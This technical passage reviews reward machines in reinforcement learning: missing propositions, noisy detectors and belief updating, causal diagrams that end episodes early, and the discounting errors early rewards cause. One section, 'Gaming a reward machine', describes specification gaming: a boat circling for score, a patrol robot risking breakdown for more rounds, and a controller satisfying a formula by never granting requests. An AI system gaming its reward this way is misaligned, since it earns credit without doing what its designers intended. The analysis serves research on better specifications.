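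A separate test suggests why the machine helps. The vision-language model estimated progress in each of a shuffled set of images showing an agent reaching a triangle and then a circle. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with the true order. Marking visited objects in yellow raised this to 0.88, and splitting the episode at the triangle raised it to 0.99. The model could recognise the objects but couldn't tell from a single image what the agent had already done, which is what a reward machine records.

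In the 3D world, true labels barely improved the results, so most of the remaining failures there must have another cause. On the robot's locking task, labels were the main problem, because the model often failed to recognise a closed drawer or window. Facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't open, can make up for some labelling errors. When the program also used them, success on the opening task rose from 49 to 98 percent.

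## What a task automaton leaves out

A task automaton describes which sequences of events earn a reward, but not which of them can happen. For example, RM-VLM's reward machine didn't include the fact that a locked drawer can't open, and most task automata contain no facts of this kind. RM-VLM succeeded far more often at opening a drawer and a window once its program also included that fact. An automaton also covers only the events that somebody has named, and it works as intended only if the detectors identify those events correctly.

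### Routes that lead nowhere

In the coffee-or-soda task of Corazza and colleagues, delivering soda earns 1 and delivering coffee earns 0.91 on average, but the map makes it impossible to deliver the soda. The agent reaches the soda through a one-way door, and a flower pot blocks the only other way out towards the office. An agent that steps on the pot is stuck there permanently. The reward machine has a branch for each drink but doesn't represent the door or the pot.

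A learner that plans with the machine alone will therefore prefer soda, which the agent can never deliver. The value iteration used for reward shaping gives the soda state a value of 1 and the coffee states an average of 0.91. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = v, the shaping reward is 0 for picking up soda and −0.081 on average for picking up coffee, so the shaping slightly favours soda.

This doesn't change which policy is best. QRM's replays also avoid the error, because they use only steps the agent has taken, and no series of steps leads from the soda to the office. The agent eventually learns that the soda earns nothing, but only after spending many episodes behind the one-way door.

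Paliwal and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve a map. A farmer with a single seed wants a tree. The task DFA accepts either planting the seed and seeing a tree grow or selling the seed and buying a tree. But a tree never costs less than a seed, so a farmer who sells the seed can never buy a tree. Paliwal and colleagues propose to supply such facts in a causal diagram alongside the automaton.

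### Why designers leave the map out

A good reply to this complaint is that a task shouldn't depend on the map. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the transition probabilities, the labelling function and the reward machine as separate components, and a simple reward machine refers only to propositions. A designer can therefore reuse the reward machine for a coffee task in another building by supplying a new labelling function. Corazza and colleagues likewise call reward machines task specifications, which a designer may want to transfer to a new environment without changing the goal.

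If somebody removes the flower pot, soda may become the better drink. The original reward machine would still be correct, but a machine without the soda branch would be wrong. Describing the task and the building separately also saves work, because 20 tasks in 20 buildings need 20 machines and 20 labelling functions, rather than up to 400 machines that each include a map.

Inferred machines can lose this advantage, as the one that omitted the coffee requirement did because every route to the office passed the coffee. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives a similar example and suggests that a general solution may require a causal model of how the propositions depend on each other.

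Some reward machines are more portable than others. In a symbolic reward machine, a guard such as 5 ≤ x < 6 refers to a place on one particular map. A general reward machine can also be tied to one map, because its rewards may depend on the environment's state. More importantly, portability is a reason to describe the task and the map separately, but not to withhold the map from the learner.

### Events without a name

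The office agent avoids breaking decorations only because "at a decoration" is one of the eight propositions. If the designer forgets to include it, an agent that walks over a vase and one that walks around it can produce the same trace. Every simple reward machine then gives both the same sequence of rewards, apart from any difference in timing. If the route over the vase is two steps shorter, discounting with γ = 0.9 makes its return 23 percent higher.

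A missing proposition is therefore worse than missing dynamics, which only slow learning, because it can change which policy is best. More training then makes the agent more likely to break the vase. Rewriting the formula doesn't help until somebody adds the proposition and a detector for it.

Ordinary reward functions have the same weakness. But an automaton comes with a short list of everything that can affect the reward, so a colleague can read through the eight propositions and look for what is missing.

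### Gaming a reward machine

An agent games its specification when it earns the specified reward without doing what the designer intended. The boat in CoastRunners did this by circling to raise an ordinary game score. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example for automaton rewards.

A robot patrols four corner rooms, A, B, C and D, and a reward machine rewards it for each completed round. An electrical wire dangles in the passage between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B through D and C and then retracing its steps. It can also try to repair the wire, but there is a 1 in 5 chance that the robot will break down permanently. If the repair works, the robot can take the short loop from then on.

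If all four sides of the loop are equally long and the repair takes no time, a safe round covers six sides and a short one covers four. Over 60 sides, the safe robot completes 10 rounds. The robot that attempts the repair completes 15 if it survives, or 12 on average. The repair has the higher expected return for every discount factor, so moving γ closer to 1 doesn't make the safe route the better choice. The designer wanted a patrol that never stops, but the reward machine gives reward for each completed round.

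Hahn and colleagues fix this by combining a reward machine with a Büchi automaton. The designer marks some transitions as accepting. The agent must first maximise its probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, then look for the highest discounted reward among the policies that achieve that maximum.

To learn such a policy, the program splits each run into two phases. In the first, the agent collects the machine's ordinary rewards, with a small chance at each step of moving to the second. In the second, only accepting transitions count, and each has a small chance of ending the run with a large reward f. If f is large enough, no number of extra rounds can make up for a lower chance of patrolling forever. How large f must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. After 350,000 episodes of Q-learning with f = 10, the robot patrolled without going near the wire.

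That experiment tested the repaired machine. The argument against the ordinary machine comes from comparing expected rewards rather than from watching a trained robot fail.

Formulas can have loopholes too, as *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) shows for programs that build a controller directly from a specification. In its example, the controller must grant every request at the next step, provided that requests keep coming and nobody repeats a request before a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this formula, because after the first request the environment must either repeat it before a grant or stop making requests. In both cases the condition fails, so the formula no longer requires any grants. A learner rewarded for satisfying the same formula could also get its reward by never granting a request.

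In both examples, every relevant event has a name, and the problem comes from how the designer combined the events. Neither work includes a trained agent that exploits a missing proposition, although the vase example shows how easily this could happen.

### One false detection

Even with a complete list of propositions, a task automaton can end up in the wrong state if a detector makes a mistake. If the detector reports coffee when there is none, the automaton moves from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee", and an agent that relies on this state walks to the office without coffee. A false report of the plant is worse, because it moves the automaton to its failure state, which it can't leave.

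Small error rates add up over an episode. If a detector has a 1 percent chance of a false report at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

With three such detectors, the chance of at least one false report is 99.8 percent. To keep the chance below 5 percent with a single detector, the designer needs a false-report rate of about 1 in 3,900. Some false reports are harmless because they don't change the automaton's state, such as a report of "office" before the agent has coffee.

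Rare events make the problem worse. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses the example of a 9-by-12 office with two coffee squares and a detector that is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If an agent spends 10,800 steps spread evenly over the 108 squares, it spends 200 on coffee squares, where the detector fires 198 times, and 10,600 elsewhere, where it fires 106 times. Only 198 of the 304 coffee reports, or 65 percent, are correct.

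### Beliefs over machine states

An agent with unreliable labels can't be sure which state its reward machine is in. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat that state as a hidden part of the environment and compare three ways to estimate it.

The naive method treats every detection as fact, so one error affects all later steps. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and revises it after every step, much as Dewidar and Umili's learned machines do. For example, if a coffee report is 65 percent reliable, the agent moves 65 percent of its belief from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee".

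This update treats each report as new evidence, which can make the agent far too confident. In one of the test worlds, a robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from pyrite. Suppose it gives a cell a 30 percent chance of containing gold. After digging there k times, its belief that it has gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51 percent after two attempts and 97 percent after ten. The correct probability stays at 30 percent, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. The 87 percent calculated above also depends on the errors being independent. They aren't if a detector always mistakes one red bin for a coffee machine, because it makes no errors until the agent passes the bin and then makes the same one every time.

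The third method, temporal dependency modelling, trains a neural network to predict the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same cell add no new information.

| Method | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Naive | Dug up pyrite at a nearby cell and left for the depot; reversed through red lights |
| Independent updating | Dug in the same cell repeatedly; waited in the hall and never entered the kitchen they had to clean |
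| Temporal dependency modelling | Dug in several different cells to improve the odds |

In the red-light case, the agent's camera faces forwards, so an agent that reverses into the junction can't see the light. Li and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the agent's estimate of the machine's state, which couldn't represent the possibility that it had run a red light. The behaviour resembles specification gaming, but the agent wasn't exploiting a faulty reward, because they trained the agents on the true rewards, including a penalty for arriving home after running a red light.

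Across four small simulated worlds, with eight runs each, temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as an agent with perfect labels and ended with similar rewards. Learners without the reward machine made little progress. The other two methods did well in some worlds and badly in others.

However, the best method needs the most supervision, because its network has to learn from histories labelled with the true machine states. The network also predicts the states of only one machine, so a new task needs a new network, whereas a coffee detector works with any task that involves coffee. The method therefore gives up part of the portability that made reward machines attractive.

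### Learning the machine from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published in October 2026, deals with a harder case in which the agent has to infer the reward machine as well. A single false label can mislead an ordinary inference method, because it looks for a machine that fits every trace. The new method, Prob-IRM, allows exceptions:

1. It converts each detector reading into a probability that the proposition is true.
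2. It draws ten definite traces at random from these probabilities for each episode.
3. It searches for the machine with the lowest total cost, counting both the machine's size and a penalty for each trace it gets wrong. Traces that come up often carry larger penalties, so the search can ignore rare ones that probably contain errors.
4. It runs the machine with independent belief updating, and looks for a new one when its beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with how the episodes really ended.

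The last step assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode succeeded or failed, for example because a person checks.

The experiments compared Prob-IRM with a correct hand-written machine, an inference method that ignores noise, and a recurrent network without a machine. They used a detector whose reports were 100, 90 or 80 percent reliable. The office results cover five sets of ten random maps, and the results with moving balls cover five random seeds.

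| Task | Prob-IRM | Inference that ignores noise | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matched the hand-written machine at every level, but learned more slowly | Good only without noise | Never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Comparable to the hand-written machine at every level | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Solved at 100 and 90 percent, worse at 80 | Good only without noise | Failed |
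| Touch red, green and blue balls in order | Close to the hand-written machine at every level | Good only without noise | Much slower |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | Solved at every level | Failed even without noise | No progress |

The noise in these tests was milder than "80 percent" suggests. Only two of the 108 squares have coffee, so a detector must be right on about 99.5 percent of steps for 80 percent of its coffee reports to be correct. If it is right on 99 percent of steps, 65 percent of those reports are correct, as calculated above, which is below the lowest level tested. In the main experiments, noise also affected only the first event the task required, except in the task that needed coffee and mail in either order, where it affected both.

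At 80 percent reliability, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each of five necessary reports is right 80 percent of the time, all five are right only about a third of the time, so the method has few clean examples of success to learn from. Noise also increased the computation needed to find the machine. For the four-place task, the search took 27 percent of the total running time on average at this noise level, and up to 75 percent, compared with under 1 percent without noise.

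When all the detectors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the correct hand-written machine. With the correct machine, each step slightly raised the agent's belief that it had already delivered the coffee, and the program ended the episode once the agent's belief that the task was over reached 50 percent. This belief grew more slowly with the machine that Prob-IRM inferred. So the machine that describes the task exactly isn't always the best one to use with unreliable labels.

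A more realistic test replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.95 for mail to 0.59 for decorations, which the agent must not break. The Prob-IRM agent did only slightly worse than the one given the hand-written machine, but neither learned to do the task well.

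Prob-IRM also inherits the flaw in independent updating. In a worked example, an agent that stays on one square and gets the same coffee report three times raises its belief from 65 to 96 percent. The paper reports little practical effect in its experiments, but these used simulated detectors with fixed error rates. That may be an easy test, because a real camera can mistake the same object for a coffee machine every time the agent looks at it.

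## Causal diagrams that tell the learner when to stop

Even with perfect detectors, a learner that uses only the task DFA can sell the farmer's seed and then spend the rest of the episode looking for a tree to buy. Paliwal and colleagues give the learner a second automaton, built from rules about the environment. Once the two automata together leave only one possible outcome, the learner records it and ends the episode.

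### Rules drawn as a graph

The rules form a temporal-logic-based causal diagram (TL-CD). This is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are LTLf formulas, and an edge ψ → φ means that ψ causes φ. The farmer's diagram has two edges:

- p → X g: if the farmer plants the seed, a tree grows at the next step.
- s → G ¬X b: if the farmer sells the seed, the farmer never buys a tree at any later step.

The diagrams are deterministic, meaning that a cause always brings about its effect, so "a planted seed usually grows" is not a valid rule. An effect can take any length of time to occur, as in p → F g, and one cause can have several effects.

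Causes must also come before effects. To check this, Paliwal and colleagues calculate four time steps for each formula, counted from the step where its evaluation starts. The best-case and worst-case satisfaction times, b_s and w_s, are the first and last steps at which a trace can satisfy the formula. The violation times, b_v and w_v, are the first and last steps at which a trace can violate it.

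| Formula | b_s | w_s | b_v | w_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F q | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| G ¬q | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |

An edge ψ → φ is allowed only if

w_s(ψ) ≤ min{b_s(φ), b_v(φ)} and w_v(ψ) ≤ min{b_s(φ), b_v(φ)}.

In other words, the cause must be settled as true or false no later than the first step that could settle the effect. The planting rule passes, because p is settled at step 0 and X g at step 1. The selling rule passes too. No finite number of steps can confirm G ¬X b, but a purchase can violate it as early as step 1. The edge X p → q fails, because its cause is settled one step after its effect.

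The inequality allows a cause and its effect to occur at the same step. It also excludes some reasonable rules, because any cause that contains "eventually", "always" or "until" has an infinite worst-case time. For example, "coffee and later mail" can't be the cause of "the door never opens". The designer can instead move the second event into the effect, which gives coffee → G(mail → G ¬door).

### From the diagram to a causal DFA

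Each edge translates into "always, if the cause holds, the effect holds", and the whole diagram is the conjunction of these formulas:

φ_C = ⋀ G(ψ → φ), over all edges ψ → φ.

The farmer's diagram becomes G(p → X g) ∧ G(s → G ¬X b). *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) uses the same translation for teams of agents, an extension that Paliwal and colleagues had left for future work. The formula describes only which events accompany or follow others, so it does not show whether such rules are causal.

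The causal DFA is the automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces satisfying φ_C. For the farmer, it must record whether a tree is due at the next step and whether the farmer has sold the seed. These two facts give four states, plus a failure state for traces that violate a rule.

Adding rules can make the automaton much larger. Ten rules of the form "after xᵢ, never yᵢ" need 1,025 states, for the same reason that visiting ten rooms in any order needs 1,024.

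The rules also have to be true of the environment. Paliwal and colleagues call a TL-CD compatible with a labelled MDP if, from every reachable pair of environment state and causal-DFA state, some continuation leads to an accepting state of the causal DFA. They can't require every trace to satisfy φ_C, because a trace that stops just after planting violates it (X g is false at the last step). Corazza and colleagues later adopted the stricter requirement that every label sequence the environment can produce satisfies the formula, which excludes the planting rule but allows the selling rule.

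### When the outcome is settled

The learner keeps track of a configuration, the pair (v_T, v_C) of the task DFA's and the causal DFA's current states. Let L(T, v_T) be the set of continuations that the task DFA accepts from v_T, and L(C, v_C) the set that the causal DFA accepts from v_C. A configuration is

- causally accepting if L(C, v_C) ⊆ L(T, v_T), so every continuation that obeys the rules completes the task;
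- causally rejecting if L(C, v_C) ∩ L(T, v_T) = ∅, so no continuation that obeys the rules completes it.

Many configurations are neither. The farmer's first decision leads to one of each kind.

| Farmer's action | Task DFA | Causal DFA | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Start | Nothing due | Neither |
| Plant the seed | Planted | Tree due at the next step | Causally accepting |
| Sell the seed | Sold | No later purchase allowed | Causally rejecting |

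After planting, every continuation that the causal DFA accepts begins with a tree growing, which completes the task. After selling, the task can be completed only with a purchase, which would break the second rule. Without the causal DFA, the learner would have to wait one step for the tree after planting, and until the end of the episode after selling.

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks programs while they run, use a similar idea. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors that output "true", "false" or "unknown" after each event. In one example, a system repeats an ordinary event until either a harmless event or an error occurs, after which only the ordinary event can occur. A monitor that uses this knowledge can confirm "no error ever occurs" as soon as it observes the harmless event, even though the run continues forever.

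*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth output, "out-of-model", for behaviour that contradicts the assumptions about the system. Paliwal and colleagues' method has no equivalent. Once a trace has permanently broken a rule, the causal DFA accepts no continuation. The set of accepted continuations is then empty, which makes it both a subset of every set and disjoint from every set, so the configuration counts as both causally accepting and causally rejecting. In the published pseudo-code, the check for rejection comes second and overrides the check for acceptance, so the episode ends with a reward of 0 and no warning that a rule was wrong.

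The learner never finds evidence against some wrong rules. Suppose the farmer could in fact sell the seed and buy a cheap tree. The learner ends every episode at the sale, so it never observes the purchase that would disprove the rule.

### Finding the configurations and ending the episode

To classify a configuration, Paliwal and colleagues run a breadth-first search through the product of the two automata and collect the task state from every reachable pair in which the causal DFA accepts. The configuration is causally accepting if all the collected task states are accepting, and causally rejecting if none are.

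The running time is at most of order 2^|P| × |T| × |C|, where |P| is the number of propositions and |T| and |C| are the numbers of states in the task and causal automata. The farmer's product has 16 possible sets of labels, four task states and five causal states, so the search follows at most 320 transitions. The number of label sets doubles with each new proposition, but the search needs no interaction with the environment.

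The learner needs this classification for every configuration. Searching from each one separately works, but two backward searches would be enough. The first finds every pair that can reach a point where the causal DFA accepts and the task DFA doesn't, and all other pairs are causally accepting. The second finds every pair that can reach a point where both accept, and all other pairs are causally rejecting.

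Training then adapts QRM, the method that keeps a separate value function for each task state. One step of an episode works like this:

1. The agent chooses an action ε-greedily, using the estimates for the current task state.
2. The environment moves from s to s′, and both automata read the labels.
3. The learner sets the total reward so far, R′, to 1 if the task DFA is in an accepting state and to 0 otherwise. If the new configuration is causally accepting, it changes R′ to 1. If the configuration is causally rejecting, it changes R′ to 0.
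4. It updates the estimate for the old state, task state and action with the reward r = R′ − R, where R is the previous total.
5. The episode ends if the agent has completed the task or the configuration is causally accepting or rejecting.

The estimates don't depend on the causal DFA's state, so the diagram adds no entries to the Q-table. Ignoring that state is sound for rejections if the rules are true. The environment state and the task state together determine which rewards are still possible, so if no reward can follow one history, none can follow any other history that leads to the same pair of states.

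### The three case studies

Paliwal and colleagues compared their method with QRM, which had the same environment and task automaton but no causal diagram. They ran each method ten times in each of three simulated worlds.

| World | Task | Causal knowledge | Result compared with QRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 17 × 9 cells | Open door a, take key k₁ and leave by exit e₁; or open door b, take key k₂ and leave by exit e₂ | After taking k₂, the agent can never reach e₂ | Converged about 1.5 times faster |
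| Office, 25 × 25 cells | Take both keys, then leave by either exit | After taking k₂ first, the agent can never reach k₁ | Converged about 3 times faster |
| Crossroad | Cross the road while the light is on | The light comes on some time after the agent presses a button, and the agent crosses exactly when the light is on | Faster on average, no factor given |

In the small office, key k₂ lies behind a one-way door, so the agent can't leave that room once it enters. The agent with the diagram learned never to open door b. If opening door b commits the task DFA to the second sequence, the configuration is already causally rejecting at the door, because completing that sequence would break the rule. The learner can then end the episode before the agent walks to the key.

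Paliwal and colleagues built the large office to test the effect of more causally rejecting states. The speed-up there was twice as large, but the map and the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

The crossroad is the only one of the three where the learner stops because success is certain. The agent has six actions: moving in four directions, pressing the button and waiting. Once it has pressed the button, the light comes on with probability 0.01 at each step, so the average wait is 100 steps. The formula for the rules is

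G(b → F X l) ∧ G(l ↔ c),

where b means that the agent presses the button, l that the light is on and c that the agent crosses.

The first rule describes the traffic light, and the second describes the agent's policy. Without the second rule, pressing the button would guarantee only that the light comes on. The agent could stand at the kerb forever, so the configuration wouldn't be causally accepting. Paliwal and colleagues make the second rule true by restricting the agent's valid actions after it presses the button, so that it can only wait while the light is off and must cross when the light is on.

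An agent that had to learn how to cross would get its reward at the button and never practise crossing. The compatibility condition doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that the agent can still satisfy the rules. In the coffee corridor, an agent with coffee can always walk to the office, so the rule coffee → F office meets the condition. With this rule, picking up the coffee is causally accepting. The learner would give the reward and end the episode at the coffee machine, so the agent would never learn to deliver the coffee. An "eventually" rule is therefore safe only if the effect follows whatever the agent does, or if the agent already knows how to bring it about.

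### Where the saving comes from

Suppose episodes last 200 steps, and half of them enter a dead branch at step 20. Stopping there reduces the average length of an episode from 200 steps to

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 110.

The learner can then run about 1.8 times as many episodes in the same number of steps. The saving depends heavily on how often the agent enters the dead branch.

| Episodes entering the dead branch | Average length with early stopping | Episodes per step, compared with no stopping |
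|---|---|---|
| 10% | 182 steps | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 110 steps | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 38 steps | 5.3 times |

Most of the steps saved by stopping come early in training, because an agent that learns to avoid the branch enters it less often. Stopping doesn't raise the chance that any one episode succeeds, because the episodes it cuts short would have failed anyway. An agent that needs 190 episodes on average to earn its first reward still needs 190, but they take fewer steps.

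The savings also depend on the starting estimates. If they are all 0, an episode that ends early with a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged, and the learner saves only the remaining steps. If they start at 2, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid experiments, the early stop immediately lowers the estimate for entering the dead branch. Without the early stop, the learner would first have to lower the estimates for the squares inside the branch. An optimistic learner can therefore save far more than the table suggests.

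At the crossroad, early stopping removes the average wait of 100 steps from each episode in which the agent presses the button. It also gives the reward as soon as the agent presses the button, so the learner doesn't have to pass the value back from the crossing.

### When the reward comes too early

Paliwal and colleagues argue that their method inherits QRM's guarantee of an optimal policy, because every continuation from a causally accepting configuration earns the reward anyway. They give no separate proof and don't state a discount factor. The argument holds without discounting or a time limit, as long as the effect actually follows. Discounting makes the return depend on when the reward arrives, which early stopping changes.

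Suppose the crossroad has a footbridge, and crossing by it also completes the task. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose the agent can either press the button at step 3 and cross at step 103, or use the bridge and arrive at step 20.

| Route | Reward due | Discounted value | Value the learner credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Step 103 | 0.99¹⁰³ ≈ 0.36 | 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 |
| Footbridge | Step 20 | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 | 0.82 |

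The bridge is worth more than twice as much as the button, but the learner prefers the button because it receives that reward 100 steps early. More training doesn't correct the error. The same error occurs with any alternative whose reward arrives between steps 3 and 103.

The wait in this example is fixed. If the light is random, as in the case study, the button is worth about 0.48, because discounting gives short waits more weight than long ones. The bridge is still clearly better.

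Rewarding the agent early can also make it choose a less reliable route. If the agent had a 10 percent chance of falling into a hole on the way to the button, the learner would still value that route at 0.87. It would then choose this slower route, which sometimes fails, over a bridge that always works.

This error can't affect the published crossroad results in the same way, because every successful route there goes through the button. Giving the reward early roughly doubles the value of every such route, so their ranking stays the same. The error also barely affects the seed example, because the tree grows only one step after planting.

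Time limits cause a related problem, which Paliwal and colleagues acknowledge. Their definitions assume that an episode can continue indefinitely. If the crossroad episodes stopped after 200 steps and the agent pressed the button at step 3, the light would not come on in time in about 14 percent of them, but the learner would still count those episodes as successes.

One remedy is not to discount. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that discounting is harmless if every episode has the same length and gives reward only at the end, because it multiplies every policy's return by the same number. When episodes can end early, discounting favours earlier success. They also show that a discount factor γ of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the discounted return within ξ of the probability of success,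 where H is the maximum length of an episode. For H = 200 and ξ = 0.05, γ must be at least about 0.99974. Giving the reward early could then change a policy's return by at most 0.05, but the agent would also gain little by taking a fast route instead of a slow one.

The learner could instead count the future reward at its value at the moment it stops. For the crossing light, that value is about 0.50 at the button instead of 1. To calculate it, the designer needs to know how long the wait is likely to be, which the rule b → F X l does not specify.

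The simplest fix is to stop early only in causally rejecting configurations. A reward of 0 is worth the same at step 20 as at step 200, so these stops don't distort the values as long as the task has no other rewards or penalties. Corazza and colleagues' later method, which is proven to converge to an optimal policy, similarly ends an episode early only where the best and worst possible future returns are both 0. At the crossroad, this restriction would remove the saving, because the agent would again have to wait for the light in every episode.

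## Adding causal rules to reward machines with random outcomes

The test for causally accepting and rejecting configurations works for a task DFA, which only accepts or rejects. A probabilistic reward machine, whose transitions can be random, can also give partial rewards, such as the 0.1 for delivering bad coffee in the coffee-or-soda task. Corazza and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest expected returns that the causal rules still allow. Their learner ends an episode early when both are 0, and they prove that ending early doesn't change which policy is best.

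### Combining the machine with the rules

The reward machine for the task has five states: no drink yet, good coffee, bad coffee, soda, and delivered. Two rules describe the map, where s stands for picking up the soda, o for the office and f for the flower pot:

- s → ¬o W f: after picking up the soda, the agent doesn't reach the office before it hits the pot.
- f → G ¬o: after hitting the pot, the agent never reaches the office.

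Together, these rules mean that an agent that has taken the soda or hit the pot can never reach the office. The smallest causal DFA for these rules has three states: "office possible", "office ruled out" and "rule broken". The last is a rejecting state that the DFA can never leave, called a rejecting sink. If the rules are true, no real episode reaches it.

The method then works like this:

1. Form the product of the two automata. Its states are pairs (u, q) of a reward-machine state and a causal-DFA state. On reading the labels ℓ, the product moves to (u′, q′) with the reward machine's own probability τ(u, ℓ, u′) if the causal DFA moves from q to q′, and with probability 0 otherwise.
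2. Keep the reward machine's rewards, except on transitions that lead to the rejecting sink. Those give a large negative reward m.
3. Run value iteration on the product. The result, v₁, is the highest expected return still possible from each state.
4. Multiply the original rewards by −1, keep the penalty m, and run value iteration again. If the result is v₂, the lowest expected return still possible is −v₂.
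5. Make every state where v₁ and v₂ are both 0 terminal, and run QRM with the resulting machine and the original signs.

Both rounds of value iteration solve

v(u, q) = max over ℓ of Σ τ(u, ℓ, u′) [ r + γ v(u′, q′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states u′ and r is the reward for the transition. The penalty is

m = −1 − (largest absolute reward) − (highest state value in the original machine).

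In the coffee-or-soda task the last two terms are both 1, so m = −3. The penalty keeps value iteration from choosing events that the rules forbid. The paper's diagram of the soda branch uses −1 instead, which gives the same values there. If the penalty is too mild, value iteration also includes some impossible events, but this only makes the calculated range of returns wider than necessary and can't cause a wrong stop.

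### The soda branch

After the agent picks up the soda, the product is in the state (soda, office ruled out). Reaching the office from there would give −3. Any other event gives 0 and leaves the state unchanged. So

v₁ = max(−3, γv₁) = 0.

Negating the rewards leaves 0 at 0, and the penalty stays at −3, so v₂ is also 0. Without the rules, reaching the office would give a reward of 1. Then v₁ = max(1, γv₁) = 1 and v₂ = max(−1, γv₂) = 0, so the return could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

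The table gives the ranges for γ = 0.9.

| Situation | Expected return without the rules | Expected return with the rules | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drink yet | 0 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.82 | continues |
| Good coffee | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | continues |
| Bad coffee | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | continues |
| Soda | 0 to 1 | 0 | ends |
| Good coffee, then soda or the pot | 0 to 1 | 0 | ends |

At the start, the highest possible return falls from 0.90 to 0.82, because the best remaining option is coffee, which earns 0.91 on average one step later. The method uses these values only to check whether they are zero, but they could also improve reward shaping. Shaping based on the original machine slightly favoured the soda. With v₁ as the potential, picking up soda would add −0.82 to the reward, and picking up coffee would add 0 on average. Corazza and colleagues suggest reward shaping as future work.

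### Why the best policy stays the same

The theorem states that the method converges to an optimal policy for the original task if the reward machine is correct and every label sequence the environment can produce obeys the rules. The proof breaks the method into three changes to the reward machine and shows that none of them prevents this convergence.

The causal DFA's state affects neither the environment's transitions nor the original rewards, so two product states that differ only in their causal state have the same optimal values. The learned policy may still depend on the causal state. To remove this dependence, the program picks any causal state that can occur with each pair of environment and reward-machine states, and uses the action learned there.

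**Penalising forbidden transitions.** If the rules are true, these transitions never occur, so no policy's return changes.

**Ending episodes in zero-value states.** For every policy π and every environment state s that can occur with (u, q), the expected return satisfies

−v₂(u, q) ≤ v_π(s, u, q) ≤ v₁(u, q).

If both bounds are 0, every policy earns exactly 0 on average from there, and stopping also gives 0.

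The last step depends on the causal DFA being deterministic. A set of labels then either breaks a rule or doesn't, however the reward machine's random transition turns out, so value iteration can ignore any set that breaks one. With a rule such as "the door usually locks", the same labels could lead to both allowed and forbidden outcomes. The penalty would then lower the average for events that can happen, and the upper bound might be too low.

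The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit. It doesn't show that the rules make learning faster.

### What the method gives up

The learner stops only where the expected return is 0, so unlike Paliwal and colleagues' learner, it never gives a reward early. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, a later paper from the same research groups, says that Paliwal and colleagues' method lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees.

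In exchange, the 2024 method doesn't save any steps when success is guaranteed. For example, the farmer's rule can be written as p → N g, "if the farmer plants the seed, a tree grows at the next step, if there is one". After planting, the rule allows only a growing tree, so the highest and lowest returns are both 1. The outcome is certain, but because the return isn't 0, the episode continues, though only for one more step.

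At the crossroad, where the wait is much longer, the method can't detect that success is certain. No finite wait breaks the rule "the light comes on eventually", so the rule's automaton has no rejecting sink and the penalty never applies. The calculation of the lowest possible return therefore still includes the case where the agent waits forever, and the range of possible returns stays at 0 to 1. "Eventually" rules like this one have no effect in this method, because a rule helps only if some event at a definite step can break it, as with "never" or "at the next step".

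Stopping only at 0 is also stricter than the proof requires. If the two bounds agree on any value x, every policy has value x from that point. The learner could end the episode there and add γx to the last reward without changing which policy is best. In the farmer example, this would mean giving a reward of 0.9 at planting instead of 1.

The same change would help in tasks that penalize each step. If the coffee task gave a reward of −0.01 per step until delivery, every continuation after the soda would have a discounted return of −0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.1. The agent's choices would no longer affect the return, but the published method would let the agent continue because the return isn't 0. The change still wouldn't help with the crossing light, whose random delay makes the return uncertain.

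### Four small worlds

Corazza and colleagues tested the method in four grids, each with some randomness.

| Grid | Task | What the rules rule out | Randomness | Steps plotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | Bring coffee or soda to the office | The office after the soda or the pot | Coffee is bad 10% of the time | 20,000 |
| 3 × 3 | Open doors A and B in any order | B after A, because A traps the agent | Opening a door fails 10% of the time | 40,000 |
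| 6 × 6 | Open doors A, B, C and D in any order | A, B and C after D, because D traps the agent | Opening B fails 10% of the time and sends the agent to D | 80,000 |
| 17 × 9 | Take key k₁ to exit e₁, or key k₂ to exit e₂ | e₁ after door b, and e₂ after key k₂ | Leaving by e₁ fails 10% of the time | 40,000 |

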